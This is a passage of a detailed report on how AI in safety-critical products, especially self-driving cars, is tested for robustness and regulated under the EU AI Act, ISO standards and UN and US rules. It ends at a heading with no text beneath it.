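Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a pedestrian in dark clothes on a wet, unlit road, and a car fails in 10 per cent of these encounters and never in any others. Its true failure rate is one in 100,000 encounters. The tester runs 1,000 simulations and makes half of them such encounters. About 50 fail, and each failure has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000, or one in 100,000, with a standard error of about 14 per cent of the estimate. Ordinary random sampling would need more than 5 million simulations to be as precise.

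The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the tester doesn't know where the failures are. Suppose the car also fails in one in 50,000 of the other encounters, perhaps because of low sun, which brings the true rate to three in 100,000. The 500 simulations of ordinary encounters would miss this problem 99 per cent of the time, and the estimate would be a third of the true rate. If one of them did fail, its weight of about 2 would raise the estimate roughly 200-fold. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of language models, where a few huge weights can make an estimate useless.

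*Subset simulation* needs less knowledge of where the failures are. It divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. The tester might first estimate how often a car comes within 5 metres of a pedestrian, then vary the runs in which it did to estimate how often it comes within 4 metres, and so on down to a collision. If there are six stages and each has a probability of one in ten, the collision has a probability of one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage, the estimate takes 6,000 runs, whereas a million ordinary runs would produce about one collision. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that industry engineers already use similar techniques but find them hard to apply when a scenario has many variables.

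*Adaptive stress testing* searches for likely failures instead of estimating a failure rate. A learning program controls the car's surroundings and chooses a new disturbance at each step, such as moving a pedestrian or adding sensor noise. It receives a reward if the car fails and loses points for improbable disturbances, so it gradually learns to produce plausible failures. For example, it scores higher if the car fails when a pedestrian steps out a little early than when one sprints into the road at random.

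*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck with this method and with a generative model that learns to produce failure scenarios. Both methods found failures in cases where ordinary random simulation had found none. The researchers then grouped the failures into typical patterns of sensor error and reproduced these patterns in other driving scenarios, which is more useful to an engineer than a long list of crashes.

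The number of failures a search finds is a poor measure of risk, because searches usually cover only a small part of the space in which failures occur (*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, 2026). Many of the faults may also hardly matter in practice. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 per cent of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a hundred such faults could improve safety less than fixing one that appears every five years. Ordinary driving finds the common faults first, which is one reason Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither ordinary driving nor scenario-based testing is always better.

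The number of scenarios a company has tested can also be misleading. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives an example in which only 4 of 52 scenarios were really different. The other 48 varied only in objects that made no difference to how the car should drive.

### When can a simulator be trusted?

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how accurately the simulation represents the road, the sensors and the other people involved.

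To show that a simulator is credible for a particular use, engineers first compare its parts with measurements. The simulated car should stop in the same distance as the real one on a wet road, and the simulated camera should produce similar noise in the dark. They then run the same scenarios in the simulator and on a test track and compare what the car does. Ideally, they record the simulator's predictions before the track tests, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results. They also have to state the conditions in which they checked it, because a simulator that is accurate in dry weather may be wrong about spray from a lorry.

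Even if the simulator correctly predicts the outcome of 60 track tests, by the rule of three it could still be wrong in up to 5 per cent of such cases. That is 5,000 times a simulated failure rate of one in 100,000. Most of the errors might be harmless, but the track tests can't show this. Engineers can learn more by choosing scenarios in which the simulator predicts a near miss, because a small error there would change the outcome.

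Zhao and colleagues find that there is still no rigorous way to turn a measure of a simulator's accuracy into a measure of risk. They propose comparing risk estimates from synthetic tests with those from real tests. Until such methods mature, a simulated failure rate is better for comparing two versions of a car than for showing that either is safe enough. Confirmed failures are more useful than failure rates because engineers can reproduce them on a track.

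### What covers the remaining risk

Tests can't rule out failures that are very rare or that nobody thought of, so a product also needs protection while in use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a common design. The main driving software proposes an action, a runtime monitor allows or rejects it, and a simpler fallback takes over after a rejection.

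One kind of monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers in its inner layers, and the monitor measures how far this list is from those of the training images. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also causes more false alarms.

When unfamiliar situations are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of these but also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of familiar situations. In a million situations, it will catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so more than 99 per cent of its alarms will be false. If it checks ten images a second, it will raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. A car can't make an emergency stop each time, so it might wait for several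 alarms in a row or slow down gently, but either choice leaves less time to react to a real problem.

A monitor that flags unfamiliar images can also miss wrong outputs, such as when the detector overlooks a pedestrian in an ordinary scene. It can reject correct outputs too, as SMIRK's second model did with some real pedestrians. The tester therefore has to measure how many of the detector's errors the monitor catches. If the monitor and the detector learned from the same data, their failures may be correlated, just like those of two detectors.

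The monitor's record can look better than it is. In Salako and Muhammad's invented example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two missed dangers, an error rate of less than 0.01 per cent. But if only 100 of the 50,000 situations were dangerous, the monitor missed 2 per cent of the dangers, and the upper bound on its miss rate is about 6 per cent. If the log records only the total number of errors, an assessor can't tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even deliberately cautious use of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

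False alarms are hard to count as well. If the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented a crash. To find out which, engineers have to replay the situation in a simulator without the braking, and the result depends on how they assume other road users would have behaved.

The fallback needs its own tests, because stopping can be dangerous too. A car that stops at the roadside on a quiet street is probably safe, but one that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is not. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback has to keep flying it. The tester also has to check that the fallback doesn't depend on the component that failed. If a car's camera breaks, for example, the fallback can't rely on images from that camera to steer to the roadside.

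Data from service can reveal problems that earlier testing missed. A company can limit the harm by starting with a few cars in easy conditions and adding more as the evidence grows. Injury crashes provide a fairly quick signal. At Waymo's current rate, a new release should have about 7 injury crashes in its first 10 million miles. If the company investigates whenever there are 13 or more, it will have a false alarm only about 2 per cent of the time, but it will detect a doubling of the crash rate only a little more than half the time. An increase in deaths would take far longer to detect, so companies also need to study near misses and minor collisions.

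Outsiders have less data. American companies must report self-driving car crashes to the government, but not how many miles the cars drive. Waymo is the only company that publishes enough data for IIHS to calculate a crash rate. The researchers also had to reduce 1,692 crash records to 977 separate incidents and read the descriptions one by one. IIHS's president, David Harkey, concludes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

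## Which industries demand this testing, and why?

Robustness tests are expensive and can delay a product, so companies usually pay for them because someone outside the engineering team, such as a regulator, court, insurer or customer, wants the results. Demand is strongest where a regulator can keep a product off the market until it has seen the evidence.

### Approval before sale, or trouble afterwards

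Airliners, and cars in Europe, need *prior approval*, which means the maker must satisfy an authority or assessor before it sells the first one. American carmakers use *self-certification*. They declare that their cars meet the rules and start selling them, though their regulator can investigate later and order a recall.

When products need approval before sale, companies test early because a missing report delays every sale. But this requirement creates demand for robustness tests only if the assessor asks for them. Under self-certification, the maker decides how much testing is enough, weighing the cost against what might go wrong later.

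In a hypothetical example, a carmaker has sold 500,000 cars, and a €1 million test would have cut the chance of a recall by 5 percentage points. If the recall requires a garage visit at €100 per car, it costs €50 million, so the test avoids €2.5 million in recall costs on average. If a wireless update at €1 per car is enough, the test avoids only €25,000 on average. Cheap updates get repairs to drivers sooner, but they also weaken the financial reason to test. Many recalls of driverless cars are already handled through updates. In 2024, Waymo recalled 672 cars after one hit a telephone pole in Phoenix, and repaired them by changing the software and maps.

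Makers also test because lawsuits can be expensive. The European Union's new product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A court will presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury in question, or if the maker withholds relevant evidence. The maker can try to prove otherwise, and good test records would help, though records of a known failure that nobody fixed would help the injured person. The threat of a lawsuit has less effect on a start-up with few assets, because it can't pay out more than it owns.

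Insurers can price these risks. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover for AI that performs worse than promised, and it examines a model before insuring it. American car insurers also fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-prevention tests influence which cars people buy.

Manufacturers pass the demand for testing on to their suppliers through contracts. A carmaker that buys a pedestrian detector, for example, can refuse to pay until it sees a test report. For systems it classes as high-risk, the EU's AI Act requires the maker and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the maker will get. An amendment adopted in 2026 added fines for companies that ignore this duty. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose AI models.

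### What Article 15 requires

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and most of its requirements apply to high-risk systems. The most important text for robustness testing, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their makers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use.

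The article then requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in themselves or their surroundings, for instance by having a backup. If a system continues to learn in use, its maker must keep biased outputs from distorting what it learns next. Systems must also withstand outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, makers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks that extract confidential data.

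According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), robustness in machine learning covers unintended changes in a model's output whether or not an attacker caused them, but the Act places adversarial examples under cybersecurity. A company that assigns "robustness" to its machine-learning team and "cybersecurity" to its network team could easily leave nobody testing for printed adversarial patches.

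The difference can also affect which evidence a maker needs. Under the 2026 amendment, a product that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but it still has to meet the robustness requirements. Medical devices can't use this shortcut because the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover them.

Article 15 of the AI Act sets no pass mark, such as a density of fog or size of perturbation that a system must withstand, or a maximum failure rate. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure performance. The documentation rules are more specific. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, lists what a maker's technical file must contain. The file must describe the test data and the measures of robustness,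 and include test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. A specialist firm can supply much of this documentation.

### How the Act reaches each industry

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself the product, and the law for that kind of product requires an outside assessment. The 2026 amendment excludes AI used only for things like convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger someone. A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes is a safety component, while software that remembers a driver's seat position normally isn't. Human supervision doesn't affect this classification, according to the Commission's draft guidelines as summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, so a diagnostic model can be high-risk even if a doctor checks every result.

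Being high-risk doesn't mean that Article 15 applies directly. That depends on where the Act lists the product.

| Product or use | Place in the Act | Effect of Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Annex I, Section A | Applies directly from 2 August 2028 |
| Cars | Annex I, Section B | The Commission must take it into account in new car rules |
| Drones | Annex I, Section B | The Commission must take it into account in new aviation rules |
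| Aircraft with a pilot on board | Not in Annex I | As for drones, through an amendment to aviation law |
| Machinery | Moved from Section A to Section B in 2026 | Machinery law must include matching requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Electricity supply, credit scoring | Annex III | Applies directly from 2 December 2027 |

Medical devices already have to pass an assessment by private organisations called *notified bodies*, which will check the AI requirements, including Article 15, in the same procedure. Notified bodies that have already shown they have the necessary skills can begin checking AI requirements under their existing status, but they must apply for a separate AI Act designation by 28 January 2028.

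Article 15 doesn't apply to cars, but according to the European Commission's *Article 107* page, Article 15's requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts certain new rules for approving vehicles. The Commission could still write a weaker rule, and it has no deadline. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendment, laws in Section B are expected to include matching requirements "in due course".

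For aircraft, the entry in Section B covers only unmanned aircraft and their parts, so airliners aren't on the list. But the AI Act also amended the EU's main aviation law, and that change isn't limited to drones. The Commission must take the same requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. The 2026 amendment extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation law. For both cars and aircraft, the duty has applied since 27 July 2026, but it will affect manufacturers only when new rules appear.

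### What changed in 2026

The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the rules for high-risk AI in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, and those for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Machinery now gets its AI requirements through its own law, a stronger arrangement than the one for cars, although machinery and cars are both in Section B. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements and apply by 2 August 2028. Until separate standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can rely on those for the AI Act.

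Medical devices stayed in Section A, but the amendment lets the Commission limit an AI Act requirement for them where medical device law already protects people at least as well. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027, and either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block its decision. Article 15 is among the requirements it could limit, so device makers planning their tests today don't yet know their exact duties.

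A maker that sells one unit of a model before the deadline can also keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption spares makers from testing old products again, but it could discourage improvements. A maker that knows its model performs poorly on a new scanner might put off a major repair, because the repaired version would have to meet all the new requirements.

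### Were the standards ready?

The EU's main reason for the delay was that companies lacked the standards they needed. The amendment's preamble also cites late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. Pala (2026) reports for the Anadolu news agency that industry and member states also doubted whether companies and regulators were ready.

A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the Commission has officially recognised as a way to meet a law. Assessors presume that a maker who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The first one for the AI Act, EN 18286, deals with quality management, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports. The Commission announced it on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. A company could follow EN 18286 and still not know how much fog its detector must withstand. The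 European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting another standard, on accuracy and robustness.

A maker can comply without a harmonised standard by describing its own solution in detail, but it must then persuade the assessor that the solution is good enough. Some product laws, such as European toy law, let a company skip the outside assessor if it follows harmonised standards. For a high-risk product, the AI Act allows this only if harmonised standards or Commission specifications also cover all the AI requirements, so the lack of a robustness standard means the company must use an outside assessor.

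The delay drew criticism from both sides. According to AI Law Wiki's *News EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, the consumer organisation BEUC thought the deal weakened key protections, while the industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE wanted deeper simplification. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. For robustness, some delay is reasonable because assessors without a common method could judge the same test report differently. But the new dates will apply even if the standards are not ready, so the same problem could return in 2028.

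The international ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers the robustness of neural networks, fills part of the gap. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical tests, and Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods. A third part on statistical methods has been in preparation. The series helps a tester choose and describe a method, but it doesn't set the limits a pedestrian detector must meet. Following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act either.

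Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes ETSI EN 304 223, which sets 13 principles for securing AI from design to retirement and covers attacks such as data poisoning. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has published guides to accuracy and robustness under Article 15 of the EU AI Act. It advises against using test data to choose a model's settings, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*.

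Standards also matter commercially to firms such as Numalis that help write them. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how the AI standards are written (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Trains, satellites, weapons and banks

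**Rail** is covered by Section B, as cars are, but trains need much more warning of an obstacle. A train travelling at 100 kilometres per hour and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 550 metres to stop, and it can't steer around anything. Siemens led a German research project, safe.trAIn, on how to prove that AI is safe enough for driverless regional trains.

**Space** agencies demand tests because they can rarely repair a satellite in orbit. In 2020 the European Space Agency launched Φ-sat-1, which used AI to discard cloudy pictures before sending the rest to Earth. An error would lose data but not hurt anyone. Radiation can change the numbers stored in a satellite's memory, so testers have to alter the model's parameters as well as its inputs. The European space standards organisation, ECSS, published a handbook on machine learning in 2024. Its advice isn't binding unless a customer writes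 it into a contract.

**Defence** has unusually strong reasons to test against attack, because the enemy will try to fool the system. The AI Act exempts purely military AI, so the demand for testing comes from customers such as the British defence ministry, which has a platform for comparing suppliers' models. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA funded the GARD programme to develop defences against adversarial examples and ways to test those defences.

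In **shipping**, the demand for testing comes partly from insurers, who normally expect a classification society such as DNV to have approved a ship. In 2023 DNV published a recommended practice for checking systems that contain AI. The AI Act lists equipment for commercial ships in Section B but recreational boats in Section A, so Article 15 could apply directly to a collision-avoidance system on a yacht but not to a similar one on a cargo ship.

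**Energy** companies face the earlier deadline of December 2027 for AI safety components that help run electricity, gas, heating or water supplies. In 2020, the French grid operator RTE organised a robustness competition in which AI programs had to keep a simulated power network running while an opponent disconnected lines.

**Factories** use AI both to protect workers and to check products. If a robot relies on a camera to slow down near people, a missed detection could injure someone, and the new machinery requirements should cover such a system. The Renault weld-inspection models that CEA-List tested are mainly for quality control, but they can also affect safety, because missing a weak weld in an axle could lead to a crash.

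**Finance** also demands this testing, although the danger isn't physical. In 2011 American bank regulators issued guidance telling banks to have people who hadn't built a model check it, and to test how it behaves with unusual inputs. Banks can lose a great deal of money if a model fails in a market unlike the one it learned from. The AI Act classes credit scoring, and risk assessment for life and health insurance, as high-risk, but exempts AI that detects financial fraud. Fraudsters change their behaviour to avoid detection, so a bank has good reason to test a fraud-detection model against attack even though Article 15 doesn't require it.

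### Where demand is strongest

Aviation probably has the strongest demand for testing per product, because an aircraft can't carry passengers without approval and the consequences of failure are severe. But few aircraft types reach the market, and many makers still keep AI out of the most critical functions. Medical devices look like a steadier source of work for a specialist firm, because there are many more products, each needs its own evidence, and Article 15 should apply directly from 2028 unless the Commission limits it.

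Cars are the most numerous product, but thousands can share one model, so car sales are a poor guide to the number of tests. European approval creates firmer demand than American self-certification, where much depends on how seriously a carmaker takes the risk of recalls and lawsuits. Defence demand can be just as strong when a ministry makes testing a condition of a contract, though it may disappear when the budget changes. Banks have been checking models for a long time, but they often use their own teams. Rail, space and shipping need careful tests for fewer systems.

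This ranking is a judgement, since there are no reliable figures for each industry's spending on robustness tests. Forecasts from market-research companies are a poor substitute because they often combine robustness tests with compliance software, advice and the use of AI to test ordinary programs. Companies that sell forecasts or testing tools also benefit when the market looks large. A firm deciding which industry to enter would learn more by counting the products that need approval in the next two years and asking their makers who will test them.

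## What must a carmaker show?

A carmaker has to show that its car stays safe when a part breaks, when every part works but the conditions are too difficult, and when someone interferes with the system. Separate standards cover these situations, including four from ISO, one of which it publishes jointly with the engineering society SAE International. The ISO standards are voluntary, but carmakers often write them into contracts with suppliers, and assessors expect to see them. UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, is law in the countries that apply it.

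### One missed pedestrian

If a car fails to brake for someone in a dark coat on a rainy night, the standard that matters most depends on why the detector missed the person.

| Cause of the miss | Standard | What the maker should have done |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty memory chip changed some of the detector's parameters | ISO 26262 | Detect the fault and switch to a safe fallback |
| Reflections on wet asphalt hid the person from the camera | ISO 21448 | Find this condition in advance, then improve the design or restrict its use |
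| The training images contained few people on rainy nights | ISO/PAS 8800 | Specify what the data must contain and test this condition separately |
| An intruder replaced the parameter file | ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 | Protect the file and detect the change |

To find the cause, investigators need the camera image, the exact version of the model and a log of hardware errors from the moment of the miss. There may be more than one cause. For example, if better training data would have helped the detector cope with the reflections, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 both apply.

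A pattern printed on a jacket is harder to classify, because the carmaker could treat it as a difficult input under ISO 21448 or as an attack under ISO/SAE 21434.

### Faults and integrity levels

ISO 26262 covers *functional safety*, which means protection against hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (S, from 1 to 3), for how often the car is in a situation where it matters (exposure, E, from 1 to 4), and for how hard it is for people to avoid the harm (controllability, C, from 1 to 3). The ratings determine the *automotive safety integrity level*, or ASIL. The standard sets this out in a table, but it amounts to adding the ratings:

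**S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A**

Lower totals require only ordinary quality management. In an invented example, a driverless taxi that fails to brake for a pedestrian in a city might get S3 because the harm could be fatal, E4 because the situation is common, and C3 because nobody is at the wheel. The total of 10 puts the hazard at the strictest level, D. If the same pedestrian detector only supports a driver who nearly always brakes in time, controllability might be rated C1, which lowers the total to 8 and the level to B.

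Higher levels require more rigorous design, more independent checks and better protection against hardware failures. For ASIL D, a usual target is that random hardware failures violate the safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. This target covers only hardware failures, so an ASIL D detector can miss pedestrians more often than that while all its hardware works perfectly.

### When nothing is broken

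ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). It deals with hazards caused by inadequate specification or performance rather than by malfunctions. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the carmaker knows about them. The carmaker has to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones.

Suppose a carmaker finds in track tests that its detector fails to detect people against wet asphalt that reflects headlights. ISO 21448 calls this a *triggering condition*. Now that the maker knows about the hazardous scenario, it can add a radar, retrain the detector or restrict the operational design domain. Nobody can count the hazardous scenarios that are still unknown, so the maker has to base its safety argument on how broadly it searched and how rarely it finds new ones.

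ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on a system's awareness of its surroundings. ISO explains that the standard therefore doesn't cover an engine controller that uses AI to improve engine performance, but that ISO/PAS 8800 does.

### Cybersecurity

ISO/SAE 21434, from 2021, describes how to protect a car's electronics against attack. Engineers list what needs protection, such as the detector's parameter file, and work out how an attacker could reach it. They then rate how feasible each attack is and how much harm it could do, and use these ratings to choose protections. Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of approval. An authority first checks the company's system for managing cyber risks, then how the company applied it to each type of vehicle. Many carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434 to prepare evidence for these checks.

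### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's specification for AI in cars, starts from the safety requirements that result from hazard analysis under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and other standards for the whole vehicle. The carmaker has to turn these into measurable requirements for the AI component.

In an invented example, a carmaker decides that its car may fail to react to at most one pedestrian in a million encounters. The car has a camera and a radar, and reacts if either detects the person. If the radar finds 99 per cent of the people the camera's detector misses, the detector may miss one person in 10,000:

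**1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000**

If the radar finds only 90 per cent of them, the detector can be allowed to miss only one in 100,000. The detector's pass mark therefore depends on the radar's measured detection rate and on how often the two fail together.

The specification treats data as something to engineer, with requirements, a design, checks and maintenance. It also calls for a safety analysis of each dataset. For the pedestrian detector, engineers might ask what would happen if labellers skipped pedestrians partly hidden by parked cars. The detector could learn to ignore those pedestrians, and test images labelled by the same people would not reveal the fault.

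Testers check the AI component on its own and again after engineers build it into the larger system. They also have to weigh virtual tests against physical ones and consider whether the model behaves the same on the car's computer as on the one used for development.

The results go into an *assurance argument*, the part of the safety case that concerns the AI. ISO devotes a clause to it that covers kinds of evidence and the roles of numerical targets and reasoning that can't be reduced to numbers. An annex works through an example and marks where the maker should justify an assumption, a step in the reasoning or a piece of evidence. For instance, the claim "the detector finds 99 per cent of people in rain" might rest on 2,000 test images, and the maker would have to explain why those images represent the rain in the places where it sells the car.

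After launch, the maker has to collect data from cars on the road and review the argument periodically. If it retrains the model, it must validate and approve the new version before cars receive it.

The carmaker has to decide how many pedestrians its detector may miss, how dense the test fog must be and which attacks to try. The specification lists typical performance measures and gives guidance on choosing thresholds, but the carmaker must set the thresholds and defend them. It also covers machine learning in general rather than the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. Two carmakers could both follow it and set very different thresholds, so a buyer can learn little from a supplier's statement that its detector "follows ISO/PAS 8800" without seeing the thresholds.

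ISO lists the specification as "to be revised", but it isn't clear what the revision will contain. ISO recorded a proposal for a separate second part on general requirements as abandoned on 16 March 2026.

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, governments at a forum run by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted global rules for *automated driving systems*, which do all the driving while they are switched on. The rules cover cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations. They don't cover systems that only assist a driver, such as ordinary emergency braking.

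An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver and must not create unreasonable risk (Gardner, *UN automated driving regulation*, 2026). To show this, the maker first needs a *safety management system*, meaning the people and procedures it uses to find and control risks from development until the cars leave service. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's account of the January draft, adds that the safety management system needs regular independent audits, both internal and external.

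The maker also needs a safety case for the driving system, supported by simulation, track tests and road tests, because no single method is enough. A simulator can repeat a child's sudden step into the road thousands of times. A track test can show whether the real brakes respond as simulated, and driving on public roads can reveal situations that nobody thought to simulate. The maker has to show that its simulator is credible, and authorities may run their own tests to confirm the maker's claims.

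Once the cars are in service, the maker must monitor them. It has to notify the authorities promptly of critical events, report other significant ones soon afterwards and send periodic reports on trends. The cars must also record safety-relevant data. The draft required makers to report an injury if someone needed medical attention. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that this could include a person who goes to a pharmacy for a bandage.

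Investigating an event is harder with an end-to-end model. It has no separate pedestrian detector, so engineers may struggle to tell whether it failed to detect a pedestrian or detected one and planned badly. Japan surveyed governments and companies about end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, respondents thought the new rules generally suited these systems and saw no need to treat them as a special case, but considered it important to be able to trace the root cause of a failure. Japan has proposed more work on tracing root causes.

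### Who is bound, and from when

Governments adopted the same technical rules twice, under two treaties with different effects.

UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty with 62 parties, including the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom. Countries that apply a regulation under this treaty accept each other's approvals, so a carmaker can get approval in one country and sell in the others. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives the parties six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties (at least 13) object. It won't bind countries that object or give notice that they won't apply it from that date.

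The other version, Global Technical Regulation 26, falls under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States, China and Canada. All three voted for it, and only Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). It dates from 24 June 2026 but binds no carmaker until a country puts it into national law. Countries that voted for it should start that process, and must explain in writing if they decide they can't adopt it, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator. China told the forum in January that its own regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions, UNECE reports. Sidley's lawyers think the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations.

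### Safety case or fixed tests?

The UN rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark, as Japan's representative explained in a session recorded in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This approach is disputed.

A fixed test is easy to understand and repeat. Every car faces the same dummy at the same speed, and anyone can check the result. But the test covers few conditions, and makers can tune a car to them. IIHS's tests in the dark gave very different results when only the dummy's clothes changed, so a car could pass a test that specified one outfit and fail with another. Short tests also let some bad cars through. A car that hits the dummy in 20 per cent of runs will complete a five-run test without hitting the dummy about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

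A safety case can cover far more, including rainy nights, worn cameras and the next software update, and the maker can tailor it to a particular car's design. But the maker also chooses the claims and the evidence, so an assessor can check each piece of evidence and still not notice that the maker left out people in wheelchairs.

The standard of a competent and careful driver is also open to many interpretations. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets makers explain how they apply it, with no presumption that one approach is better than another. Two makers could therefore use different comparisons, and the same car could pass one and fail the other. One maker might compare its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers in the same city. Another might simulate an alert driver with a fixed reaction time and require its car to avoid every crash this driver would avoid.

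Carmakers and consumer advocates in the United States both want more measurable criteria, for different reasons. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that American makers certify their own cars, so they have to be able to tell whether a car complies. It doesn't see how they could tell under a rule that the car must not cause collisions, or under one that requires them to cover foreseeable scenarios without saying how many are enough. Consumer Reports (2026), which tests products and campaigns for buyers, wants criteria that the regulator can enforce.

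Consumer Reports and the Alliance disagree about who should review a safety case. Consumer Reports wants independent experts or the regulator to do so, because otherwise the maker alone decides whether its car is safe enough. The Alliance opposes a review before sale. It argues that no country yet has the expertise to assess safety cases in such depth and that long reviews would delay technology that could save lives. It also worries that lawyers for injured people could use a company's frank analysis of its weaknesses against it. That last concern deserves attention, since a maker that fears its own documents will probably write less useful ones. But a lack of expertise isn't a good reason to let makers judge themselves, because regulators can hire or train people.

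Lawmakers can use more than one approach. The EU's existing rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, combine performance tests with the maker's own safety documentation. This seems the best arrangement, because fixed tests can set a minimum that carmakers must meet whatever their safety case argues, and the safety case can cover the rest. The minimum is especially useful if the authority picks some of the test conditions without telling the maker in advance. The public also appears to support a minimum test. In a Consumer Reports survey of American adults, 59 per cent strongly supported a "vision test" for self-driving cars and another 20 per cent somewhat supported one.

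### The United States: sell first, investigate later

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The law requires these standards to be objective and measurable, which is easier to achieve for braking distances than for safety cases. No federal standard specifies how well an automated system must detect people. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency has started work on performance requirements for such systems.

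A company needs NHTSA's permission in advance only if its vehicle breaks an existing federal standard, for example because it has no steering wheel. It can then apply for an exemption. NHTSA now attaches operating conditions to exemptions and can change them as the system develops, so a company might start at low speed in one district and expand later. A driverless car that meets the federal standards may still need a state permit. The rules for road tests vary by state, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation notes, and California requires permits both to test and to deploy driverless cars.

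NHTSA's main source of information is a 2021 order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and some driver assistance. Before that, the agency often learned of such crashes from the news. In 2025 it narrowed the order to focus on crashes more likely to need follow-up. Consumer Reports wants companies to report miles driven as well.

If NHTSA suspects a defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation. It may then move to an *engineering analysis*, a more detailed study, and ask for a recall. A maker can also start a recall itself, and its filing must describe the defect and the repair. As a result, the public often learns about a robustness failure only after it happens on the road.

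### Floods, road works and glare

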